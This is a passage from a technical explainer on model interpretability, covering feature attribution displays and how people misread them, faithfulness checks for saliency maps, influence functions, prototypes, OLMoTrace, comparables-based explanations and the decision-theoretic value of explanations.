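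The proof doesn't specify how to calculate f(S), the output when only some features are present, and most models can't accept an input with gaps. SHAP uses the average output over the possible values of the missing features, and programs usually simplify this calculation by treating features as independent. Words in real text are not independent, since "York" often follows "New". Exact calculation is also slow because the number of sets doubles with each added feature, so a text of 20 words has 1,048,576 of them. Programs therefore estimate the values, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews many ways to do this.

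Someone also has to decide what counts as a feature, and changing that choice changes the scores even when the formula stays the same. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, argue that this choice is central for images. A pixel means little by itself, and a square patch may cut an object in half. Their method uses connected shapes as the features.

### Turning scores into a picture

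Suppose a model classifies a hotel review as positive. The scores towards "positive" are +0.35 for "wonderful", −0.30 for "small", +0.08 for "staff" and −0.05 for "room". A designer could display them in at least four ways:

| Display | Result |
|---|---|
| One flat colour for every score above 0.15 in size | "wonderful" and "small" look the same |
| Top three words, darker for larger scores | "wonderful" and "small" are dark, "staff" is faint |
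| Two colours, for and against | "wonderful" and "staff" in one colour, "small" and "room" in the other |
| Supporting words only | "wonderful" and "staff" |

All four displays accurately show the same scores, but a reader of the first may conclude that "small" helped make the review positive. The last display makes the review look one-sided, even though the model found nearly as much evidence against its answer as for it.

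Researchers have made each of these choices. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), a study of fake hotel reviews, the program marked the ten most important words. Red words pointed to a fake review, green words to a genuine one, and darker shades meant a stronger association. The same study also took scores from BERT's attention weights, which run from 0 to 1. Because these scores have no negative values, their highlights could only be one colour. Ribeiro and colleagues used two colours for words but sometimes showed only the supporting patches of an image.

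A display that always highlights a fixed number of words will mark some even when no word mattered much. If the display uses a cut-off instead, such as the 0.15 in the 2022 version of the quiz, the number of highlighted words varies, and a word that scored just below the cut-off looks the same as one that scored zero. Colours also have no standard meaning. In the medical experiment described earlier, for example, red marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability.

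Prabhakaran and colleagues can present one set of Shapley scores as a heat map, a bar chart or a sentence. The heat map adds up the scores of all the shapes that cover a pixel. Suppose a large shape scores +0.4 and a small circle inside it scores −0.4. The heat map leaves the circle blank, as if it had no effect on the model's output, but the bar chart shows two long bars in opposite directions.

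Readers can also misjudge a clear display. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word was to the model. Each word had red shading of random strength. The shading had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But people also gave higher ratings to longer words (up to about eight letters), to words in short sentences and to words that expressed strong feelings.

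Longer words have a larger coloured area, which probably explains why people overrated them. The effect of emotional words suggests that people mixed the model's reasons with their own. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important. People also judged shades relative to the rest of the sentence, so they could interpret the same red differently in different sentences. Some treated very faint colour as quite different from no colour.

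In a later experiment with 60 people, Schuff and colleagues showed the scores as bars, separate from the text. This removed the effect of word length, though people still judged scores relative to one another. A second remedy was to adjust the colours to cancel the predicted errors. This stopped ratings from drifting over the session, but word length then biased them in a different way.

Neighbouring words also affect how people read highlighting. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate words such as "York" in "New York" in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. With random scores, strong shading on the preceding word raised the rating if the two words formed a phrase and lowered it if they were unrelated. The pattern differed with real SHAP scores, so designers have no simple rule for correcting the effect.

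### What readers cannot learn from a highlight

A highlight shows which word mattered but not why. In the hotel reviews, "Chicago" was strongly associated with fakes. The people who wrote the fakes had never stayed at the hotels and tended to name the city, while real guests named specific places. Someone who sees "Chicago" in red is unlikely to work this out. This may partly explain why highlights without the model's answer only slightly improved people's performance at a similar task in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018).

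Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, find the same difficulty in fake reviews generally. Real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, and people judge them by qualities such as coherence and experiential detail, which individual words don't show. The researchers had a language model write explanations that referred to the cues people use, and compared these with highlighted words. The 166 participants rated the written explanations better on several measures, including how understandable and how persuasive they were. These ratings don't show whether the explanations helped people detect more fakes. An explanation based on cues readers already use will also tend to sound sensible, whether or not the classifier used those cues.

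Highlights also don't show how words combine. In the two-word example, A and B add 0.1 more together than they do separately, and the Shapley calculation splits this extra 0.1 equally between them. A different model might output 0.5 with neither word, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The Shapley values are again 0.25 and 0.15, so a reader who sees only these scores can't tell the two models apart. In the second model, A could be "not" and B "bad", with the output measuring praise. The highlight would then mark "bad" as support for praise, even though the word lowers the output when it appears alone.

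A sensible highlight also doesn't mean that the answer is right. A quiz question whose answer is Boyoma Falls would probably mention Kisangani and the Lualaba. If a model guessed the Congo River, highlighting those words would still make sense even though the answer was wrong.

An odd highlight can be more informative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new posts from the same collection. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who recognises a header can see that the classifier would be unreliable outside this collection, which its accuracy alone did not show. The highlight revealed this problem with the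 model, though the prediction for that post could still have been correct.

### Testing whether highlights are faithful

These uses all depend on the scores being faithful to the model. For a neural network, there is usually no correct set of scores to compare them with. One common test removes the highest-scoring parts of the input first and measures how quickly the model's output falls. If it hardly falls, the scores were poor. But an image with patches greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall for that reason alone. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the results depend on how the tester alters the features and that different versions of such tests can disagree.

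Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a more basic check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a heat map of attribution scores. They reasoned that if the map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In one test they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In another they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise them and could learn nothing general.

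Plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which calculates gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a model.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the scores were displayed. When Adebayo and colleagues showed only the size of the scores, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers, but the similarity to the original map disappeared almost at once when they kept the signs. The method multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so the shapes in the picture show through even if the gradients are meaningless. Someone who saw only the map without signs could mistake it for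 a sound explanation.

Later work made these verdicts less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so both passed. The result of the check thus depends on the task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that it also depends on how the tester randomises the weights. Passing does not prove that a map is faithful, since a map can change with the model and still misrepresent it.

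Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious doubt in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 photographs of each, some with an added translucent watermark. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In a second version, half of each had it, so it was useless. A third version had no watermarks. They then tested all the networks on the same new photographs, with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP.

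The two groups of networks had learned different things. Those trained with the useful watermark had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar photographs, which fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. Those trained with the useless watermark had an AUROC of 0.89 in both conditions. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, they should have been much higher for the watermark in the first group.

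Clark and colleagues compared attribution maps from networks for which a watermark had been either a useful or a useless clue in training. Whenever a test photograph had a watermark, that area got about twice the average attribution, whichever way the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in its share of the attribution, depending on the method, while its usefulness in training explained only 2% or 3%. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues conclude that visually prominent structure affects the scores much more than relevance to the task does.

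One objection is that a network may respond to a watermark that carries no information about the animal, for example because it has to subtract the watermark from the fur underneath. Highlighting the watermark would then be faithful. This could explain a high score for the useless watermark, but not why the score was almost the same for networks that depended on it so differently.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the number code for colours, so that dark pixels had high values, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and accuracy was about the same. But with two of the methods, the bright watermark now got less attribution than the same area got without it. This also happened with integrated gradients, for networks trained with watermarks. The formula partly explains this, because a pixel close to a zero baseline can't score highly.

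The experiment covered networks that classify images, and the analysis ignored the signs of the scores. It did not test LIME or highlighted text. Words don't have edges or brightness, so this particular bias may not carry over to text, but a comparison is still needed. A highlighted watermark is evidence that the model relies on it only if the highlight is weaker for a model that doesn't.

### Do more correct highlights help people understand a model?

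Researchers try to make attributions more faithful partly because they expect this to help people understand models better. Baer and colleagues tested this expectation by varying how correct the highlights were. They simulated both the data and the AI so that they would know the right answer exactly. Each of their 200 participants saw wavy lines of 200 points. In each line, a stretch of 30 points contained either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B). The rest of the line rose and fell at random by similar amounts, so the stretch was hard to find without help.

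A heat map marked where the AI had supposedly found its evidence. For one group, it covered exactly the right stretch. For the other groups, the experimenters slid it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right stretch. Participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 lines, learning the answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half right.

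| Overlap with the right stretch | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It barely changed between 70% and 55%, and the experimenters could rule out a drop of ten points or more. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive, as the data fit anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. If two attribution methods differ in faithfulness by only 15 points, we can't tell from this experiment whether users would benefit from the more faithful one.

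Individual scores varied more than the averages suggest. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the test lines correctly, while many others did little better than guess. When the highlights were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Poorer highlights mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all. Even a perfect heat map showed only where the evidence was, and people still had to notice whether the line rose or fell there. Across the four groups, 23 people described the AI's rule only in terms of the coloured areas, without mentioning the shape of the line.

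People who could predict the AI well also couldn't always explain it. Of the 23 people who predicted it best with correct highlights, only 12 named peaks and valleys when asked what the AI used. Some of the others may have understood more than they wrote, since an abstract pattern is hard to put into words. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to chance. With fully correct highlights, 59% agreed.

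Baer and colleagues had no group without highlights, so they can't tell whether the poor heat maps misled people or just didn't help. They made the poor heat maps by sliding a single block sideways, whereas real attributions may be scattered or biased towards prominent features. The lines also meant nothing to the participants, but a doctor or a quiz player might notice that a highlight is in the wrong place. Finally, the simulated AI always classified correctly, using the rule that separated the classes, so the experiment didn't test cases like the newsgroup classifier, where an accurate highlight exposed a bad rule.

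## Showing relevant examples

An example shows the decision-maker another case, usually from the training data, with its correct answer, whereas a highlight marks part of the case they are already looking at. Developers call an example "relevant" for three different reasons: it is similar to the current case, it influenced the model's prediction, or it is typical of the predicted class. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) defines relevance as average similarity, whereas *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) also counts measures of influence as relevance metrics. These three criteria can select different examples from the same training set.

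### Nearest neighbours

To find similar examples, a program needs a way to compare cases as numbers. A neural network already provides one. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, and the network chooses a class from the list produced by its last hidden layer, the one just before the output. A program can find a case's nearest neighbours like this:

1. Run every training example through the network and save its list from the last hidden layer.
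2. Do the same for the new case.
3. Measure how close the new list is to each saved one.
4. Show the closest examples with their labels.

The choice of similarity measure can change which training example counts as most similar to a new case. Suppose the new case is (1, 2) and two training examples are (2, 4) and (1, 1). The first example is more similar by cosine similarity, scoring 1 because it points in the same direction as the new case, while the second scores 0.95. But the second is closer by ordinary distance, at 1 unit away compared with 2.24 units for the first.

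A program could also compare the raw inputs, but this ignores the model, and two photographs may have similar pixels only because both have a green background. Hanawa and colleagues applied a randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues had devised for saliency maps. They replaced a trained network with a random one, which should change the ranking of examples. Rankings by last-layer similarity passed the test, but rankings by raw input and rankings that combined all the hidden layers failed. Examples chosen using the network's internal numbers therefore don't necessarily depend on what it has learned.

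### Influence functions

After training, a network classifies new cases with its weights and doesn't look up old examples, so the most similar example may have done little to produce the answer. The 2019 quiz program was different because it took its guess directly from the best-matching document. An example's influence is how much the prediction would change if the developer removed that example and retrained the model.

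Retraining a large model once for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. If we remove training example *z*, then

change in loss on the new case ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(new)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- L is the loss, the penalty that training reduces.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on example *z*. It describes how that loss responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. (The gradients behind highlights describe changes in the input instead.)
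- ∇L(new) is the same thing for the new case. The ᵀ means that we multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more importance to changes in the weights that the rest of the training data hardly resists.
- n is the number of training examples.

A positive score means that the example helped, because removing it would increase the loss, while a negative score means that it did harm. In real use nobody yet knows the right answer to the new case, so a program can calculate the loss as if the model's own answer were right. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score then means that the model would be less confident in its answer without the example.

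Koh and Liang checked the formula on a small image classifier by removing each of the 100 most influential examples and retraining. The estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

### A similar house and an influential one

Suppose a model estimates house prices by multiplying the floor area by a single rate. Its developer fits the rate to four past sales by minimising the squared error, which gives $3,000 per square metre. The estimate for a new house of 110 m² is therefore $330,000. This model is simple enough for us to remove each sale in turn and fit the rate again:

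| House | Floor area | Sale price | Change in the estimate without this sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 m² | $300,000 | None |
| B | 200 m² | $500,000 | +$10,500 |
| C | 200 m² | $500,000 | +$10,500 |
| D | 400 m² | $1,300,000 | −$48,900 |

House A is the most similar to the new house, but removing it changes nothing because the other three sales give the same rate. House D is the least similar but has the most influence, because the model underestimates its price by $100,000 and its large area gives that error a lot of weight in the fit.

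The influence formula can also estimate how much a prediction changes when a sale is removed. For this model, we multiply the new house's area, the old house's area and the amount by which the model underestimates the old price, then divide by the sum of the squared areas. For D, this gives 110 × 400 × $100,000 / 250,000 = $17,600. Removing D actually lowers the predicted price by far more, because the formula assumes a small change to the training data and D is one of only four sales. The formula's result for B, $8,800, is much closer to the actual change.

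If a screen shows House A under the heading "This estimate is based on", a reader who knows that A was a cheap sale between relatives may throw the estimate out, even though the model would have given the same figure without A. If the screen shows House D as a "similar house", the reader may think the model wrongly treated a modest home as a mansion, and reject an estimate that A's price supports. Similar examples help readers judge whether an estimate is plausible, while influential examples help them find out how the training data led to it.

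Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both correctly identified a photograph as a fish. For one, training photographs had less influence the more their pixels differed from the new photograph's. For the other, a neural network, one of the most helpful training photographs was of a dog. A quiz player or a doctor would learn little from that, but a developer can use it to understand how the network separates dogs from fish.

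Influence can also help a developer find bad data. Koh and Liang used data on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who hadn't returned, leaving four, and the model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children. The cause wasn't obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

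Influential examples can look absurd to someone who expects similar ones. Hanawa and colleagues call it a minimal requirement that the top example should belong to the predicted class, to avoid explanations like "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog". They measured how often several methods met it:

| Method | Top example in the predicted class |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of raw inputs | 67% |
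| Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer | 89% |
| Influence function | 37% |
| Relative influence, which reduces the effect of unusual examples | 78% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 99.6% |

"Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations" recommends the cosine similarity of gradients. This measure scores almost perfectly partly because the gradient depends on an example's label as well as its content, so examples with different labels tend to have gradients that point in different directions. The low score for influence functions suggests that they are a poor choice for a screen labelled "similar cases". It doesn't show that they are unfaithful, since they passed the randomisation test and a dog photograph can help a model recognise a fish.

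### Prototypes

A prototype is a training example that represents a whole group. Bien and Tibshirani describe a way to choose prototypes in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012). Any training example can be a prototype, and it covers all the examples within a certain distance of it. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains, the method looks for the set with the lowest total of three costs:

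- the number of examples that no prototype of their own class covers
- the number of times a prototype covers an example of another class
- the number of prototypes, multiplied by a constant λ

Suppose three prototypes leave five patients uncovered and wrongly cover two. With λ = 1 per prototype, the total is 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A fourth prototype that covers three of the uncovered patients reduces the total to 8, so it is worth adding. With λ = 4, it would raise the total from 19 to 20. By choosing λ, the developer decides how much detail to give up for a shorter list.

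Not every class has a few typical members, so how well a small set of prototypes can replace the full training data depends on the dataset. On a set of diabetes records, classifying new patients by the nearest of 12 prototypes gave an error rate of 24.2%, compared with 28.9% when using the nearest of all 512 training cases. On a set of glass samples, one version of the selection method cut 143 cases to 17, but the error rate rose from 32.4% to 47.9%. On a set of vowel sounds, the method kept all 352 cases.

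Another method, MMD-Critic, chooses prototypes that together resemble the whole data set. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) gives its formula, which for *m* prototypes z and *n* data points x is

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(z_i, z_j) − (2/mn) Σ k(z_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_j)

Here k measures how similar two examples are. The first term is high when the prototypes are alike, and the second lowers the total when they are close to the rest of the data. The third doesn't depend on which prototypes we choose. The program starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever example reduces the total most. A developer can also add "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly. For handwritten sevens, the prototypes might be one with a crossbar and one without, and a criticism might be a seven that looks like a one. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi,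 2017) also gives each prototype a weight to show its importance.

A prototype is a typical example of its class, so it may be unlike the current case and have little influence on the prediction. In the house example, B and C are the most typical sales. Prototypes chosen from the data alone don't show how a separate model works. They explain a prediction directly only if the model classifies new cases by comparing them with those prototypes.

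### Similarity and influence in language models

A language model's training data can contain billions of documents, so it matters whether a quick search for similar text can replace an estimate of influence, which takes far more computation. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for factual statements, such as the country where Carleton College is located. The search used BM25, a word-matching formula related to tf-idf, and the influence estimates came from TrackStar, the paper's own gradient-based method. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact.

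TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model. Chang and colleagues measured this by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and checking how much more probable the right answer became. Some influential passages did not state the fact and instead reinforced common names or the kind of answer the model was already likely to give. Influential passages and passages that stated the fact overlapped more in larger models with more training. One extra step doesn't show how the model would have answered if it had never been trained on the passage, but retraining an 8-billion-parameter model for each test was not practical.

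Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did retrain, using much smaller models. They trained one on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported the facts in their test, such as those mentioning both Paris and France. The first model learned only 261 facts that the second did not. For each of these, the researchers looked at the ten sentences that the influence formula ranked as most influential. With a common approximation of the Hessian, 19% of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and 66% mentioned only one.

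A sentence about Paris alone may help a model learn that Paris is in France, so these results aren't necessarily mistakes. Others look like side effects of the calculation. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a scaling step that gives very short texts extra weight. They also list theoretical problems: the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in neural networks, and the real effect of removing an example varies with the randomness of training.

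Different methods also disagree about which examples matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The rankings from gradient-based methods were almost uncorrelated with those from general-purpose measures of text similarity. They also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and only methods of the same kind consistently predicted each other's rankings with more than 75% accuracy. A developer who replaces influence with text similarity to save money will usually show people different documents.

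### OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for exact matches between a language model's answer and all of the model's training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a version that searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. It works only for models whose training data the operator can search. It has five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
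2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The program multiplies the overall frequencies of a stretch's tokens and prefers the lowest results, which favours long stretches and rare words. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten snippets for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge snippets from the same document.
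5. Rank the documents with BM25 by how well they match the user's prompt and the whole answer. Stronger colours mark the more relevant documents and stretches.

The search is fast because the program uses an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer. GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant, and 55% of the top five.

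In OLMoTrace, a user can click on a highlighted phrase, read the training documents that contain it and often open the original web page. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in the model's training data. Systems that search for documents before answering can look similar on the screen, but they give the documents to the model as input. OLMoTrace searches after the model has finished, so the documents it finds could have influenced the answer only through training.

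Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. OLMoTrace doesn't use the model's weights in its search, so it would find the same matches if a person had typed the answer. A match therefore can't by itself show what the model learned from. The model might have learned the fact from hundreds of paraphrases that an exact search would miss. If a phrase appears in 5,000 documents, the user sees ten of them, and removing any one from the training data would probably make no difference.

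In another example, the model solved a competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one line of its calculation in the training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. The model may have memorised that line or learned to do such calculations from many others. To find out which, a researcher would have to retrain the model without the line or use a good estimate of the line's influence. A match also doesn't show that a statement is true, because the training data contains false statements that the model can repeat word for word.

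### What people can and cannot check

A labelled example lets people use knowledge that the model may not have. An estate agent who sees House A beside the estimate may know that it needed a new roof. A doctor may notice that an earlier patient had the same rash but was taking a different drug, or that the earlier diagnosis was wrong. Neither a confidence score nor highlighting on the current case can show this information, because it is in the other case or in the person's memory.

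Examples take time to examine. OLMoTrace first shows about 80 tokens (roughly 60 words) of each document, so reading five snippets takes over a minute at an ordinary reading speed, while reading a percentage takes a second. People can compare photographs much faster, but someone comparing two patient records has to check many values and decide which differences matter.

People may also disagree with the model, or with one another, about what counts as similar. *HIVE* (2021), a method for testing visual explanations on people, measures how closely participants' similarity judgments match a prototype-based model's, and whether the explanations help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable because people differ greatly when they put numbers on vague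 concepts. It also objects that HIVE hides the model's similarity scores from participants. Hiding the scores could make the model's comparisons look worse than they would in use, though participants who saw the scores might simply repeat them.

A good match can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose an app identifies a poisonous jack-o'-lantern mushroom as an edible chanterelle and shows four photographs of chanterelles. The photographs may look like an excellent match, because the resemblance that caused the model's error can also mislead the person. Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 report that people had more confidence in predictions explained by similar cases than in those explained by contributing features.

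The app could reduce this risk by also showing the closest examples from the second most likely class. If the five nearest neighbours are three chanterelles and two jack-o'-lanterns, a display limited to the predicted class hides the jack-o'-lanterns, which are the best reason to doubt the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues' requirement that examples agree with the prediction has this drawback. They argue that examples from another class may lead people to ignore a model even when it is right.

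### Comparables with adjustments

Even a well-chosen example differs from the current case, and the reader has to work out what each difference is worth. Estate agents face this problem when they value a house from recent sales of similar ones, called comparables, and they adjust each price for the differences. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, built the same idea into an explanation of a model's predictions. One of their screens showed a house that had sold for $600,000 and adjusted it to match the house in question:

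| Change to the comparable | Effect on price | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

The same process reduced the price of a second comparable house from $710,000 to $662,300 (figures are rounded). The program then averaged the two adjusted prices, giving more weight to the more similar house, and arrived at about $620,000.

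The program derives the adjustments from the model by changing a comparable step by step until it matches the house in question and tracking how the model's prediction changes. It looks for a path that stays close to the model's predictions, has few changes per step, changes each attribute only once and avoids large jumps. Zhang and colleagues call this path a trace. A simpler method, linear adjustment, fits a straight line to the model's behaviour around each comparable, as LIME does, and extends it to the house in question. This works badly if, for example, the effect of extra floor space levels off in large houses.

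A reader can check each step against their own knowledge. In the example, moving a twentieth of a mile closer to downtown adds $44,800, which seems far too much. The starting prices come from real sales, so the final estimate can differ from the model's prediction, which was $504,600 for this house. The two figures are more than $100,000 apart, and the reader has to decide which to believe.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the calculations without users. Traces gave estimates closer to both the true values and the model's predictions than linear adjustments or unadjusted comparables did. They then watched 25 students use the displays. With unadjusted comparables, some students relied on only the closest one or two, and one student said the third differed in too many ways. Several found the full trace overwhelming and usually kept it collapsed, though they liked being able to open it.

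The main experiment had 330 participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of four displays: comparables alone, or comparables with a linear regression fitted to them, with linear adjustments, or with traces. The number of comparables varied from one to four. Participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value, and the researchers used its midpoint as the estimate.

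People who saw traces made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than people who saw any of the other displays. Adding linear adjustments to comparables was no better than showing comparables alone. Errors were smaller with two comparables than with one, but rose again between three and four. Ratings of helpfulness and ease of use did not differ reliably between the displays, so they would not have identified the one that worked best.

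The experiment doesn't show whether people understood the model better. All four displays included a combined estimate, and the estimate from traces was the most accurate, so participants could have done better just by staying close to it. The experiment could have tested this with a group that saw the same estimate without the comparables or adjustments. It also had no group that saw only the model's prediction, so it can't show how much the comparables helped.

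Five property professionals who tried the displays liked changing one attribute at a time, which matched how they work. One objected that the houses in the middle of a trace don't exist and have no market price, so building further adjustments on them could add uncertainty. The researchers had chosen the comparables in advance, but some of the professionals said finding enough good ones was a large part of the difficulty.

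## How an interpretation can improve or worsen a decision

The comparables experiment couldn't show how much people gained from the comparables themselves. To measure that gain, you first need to know how much people could have gained. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to calculate this, which treats an interpretation as information and values it by how much it raises the expected payoff of a particular decision.

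The main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Suppose 30% of her patients have the disease. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and skipping it always scores 0.5. (The scores are artificial, since skipping the biopsy scores the same whether or not the patient is sick.) If the doctor knows only the 30% figure, she expects a score of 0.3 from a biopsy, so she skips it for everyone and gets 0.5.

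Now suppose the doctor can use the patients' records to divide them into two equal groups, with risks of 60% and 0%. She orders biopsies for the first group, which yields 0.6 on average, and skips them for the second, which yields 0.5. Her average rises from 0.5 to 0.55, so the records are worth 0.05 per patient. If the two groups had risks of 40% and 20% instead, the records would be worth nothing, because neither risk is above 50% and she would still skip every biopsy.

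### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Suppose that a model also reads the records and gives the doctor a prediction with an interpretation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from the interpretation. The argument has four premises:

1. A program computes the interpretation from the input and the prediction.
2. The reasoner already has the input and the prediction.
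3. She knows how they relate to the truth, such as what share of patients with this record and this prediction have the disease.
4. She always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

Compare two such reasoners, only one of whom sees the interpretation. The one who sees it can ignore it, so she does at least as well as the other. The one who doesn't see it can compute it from what she has, so she also does at least as well. Their expected payoffs must therefore be equal:

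R(input, prediction, interpretation) = R(input, prediction)

Here R is the best expected payoff achievable with the information in brackets. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If you can produce one signal from another without knowing the truth, the new signal can't be more valuable than the original in any decision. LIME also makes random choices, but random numbers unrelated to the patient can't improve the decision either. The same reasoning applies to the prediction, which the model computed from the input, so an ideal reasoner with the full record wouldn't need the model.

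No doctor makes ideal use of the available information. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people an interpretation is assuming that they fall short of this ideal. Any benefit comes from helping people use information that was already available.

### Three values for one decision

Take 100 of the patients, 50 with a risk of 60% and 50 with no risk. Without an interpretation, the doctor recognises only 25 of the high-risk patients. Two displays change her decisions in different ways:

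| Decision-maker | Biopsies, high risk | Biopsies, no risk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows only the 30% figure | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Doctor without an interpretation | 25 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Doctor with display A | 40 | 0 | 0.540 |
| Doctor with display B | 40 | 10 | 0.490 |
| Ideal reasoner | 50 | 0 | 0.550 |

Guo and colleagues define three values, which for this example are:

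- **Theoretical value: 0.05.** This is the gap between the ideal reasoner and someone who knows only the 30% figure.
- **Human-complementary value: 0.025.** This is the part of the gain that the doctor's own decisions don't already capture. To calculate it, we give the ideal reasoner those decisions instead of the records. The 25 patients she would biopsy have a risk of 60%, and the other 75 have an average risk of 20%, so the reasoner follows her and gets 0.525.
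- **Behavioural value: +0.015 for display A and −0.035 for display B.** This is the change in the doctor's actual results when she sees the interpretation.

Display B helps the doctor find the same high-risk patients as display A, but it also leads her to order ten useless biopsies. Her payoff is lower than if she had ordered no biopsies at all.

The theoretical value is the same for every interpretation, because it depends only on the input and the decision. Researchers can use it to reject an unsuitable task before they recruit participants. Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate it at about 0.12 for a decision about heart disease. That is roughly a quarter of the payoff without information, so there was room to improve the decision.

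Guo and colleagues also calculated what an ideal reasoner could learn from the interpretation alone, without the X-ray. Similar patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP scores, but all of them provided much less than the full 0.12, so most of the benefit would have to come from helping doctors read the X-ray itself. They warn that the ranking may not match what works in practice. The doctors' decisions in this example also came from a rule applied to radiology reports.

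### What real people are missing

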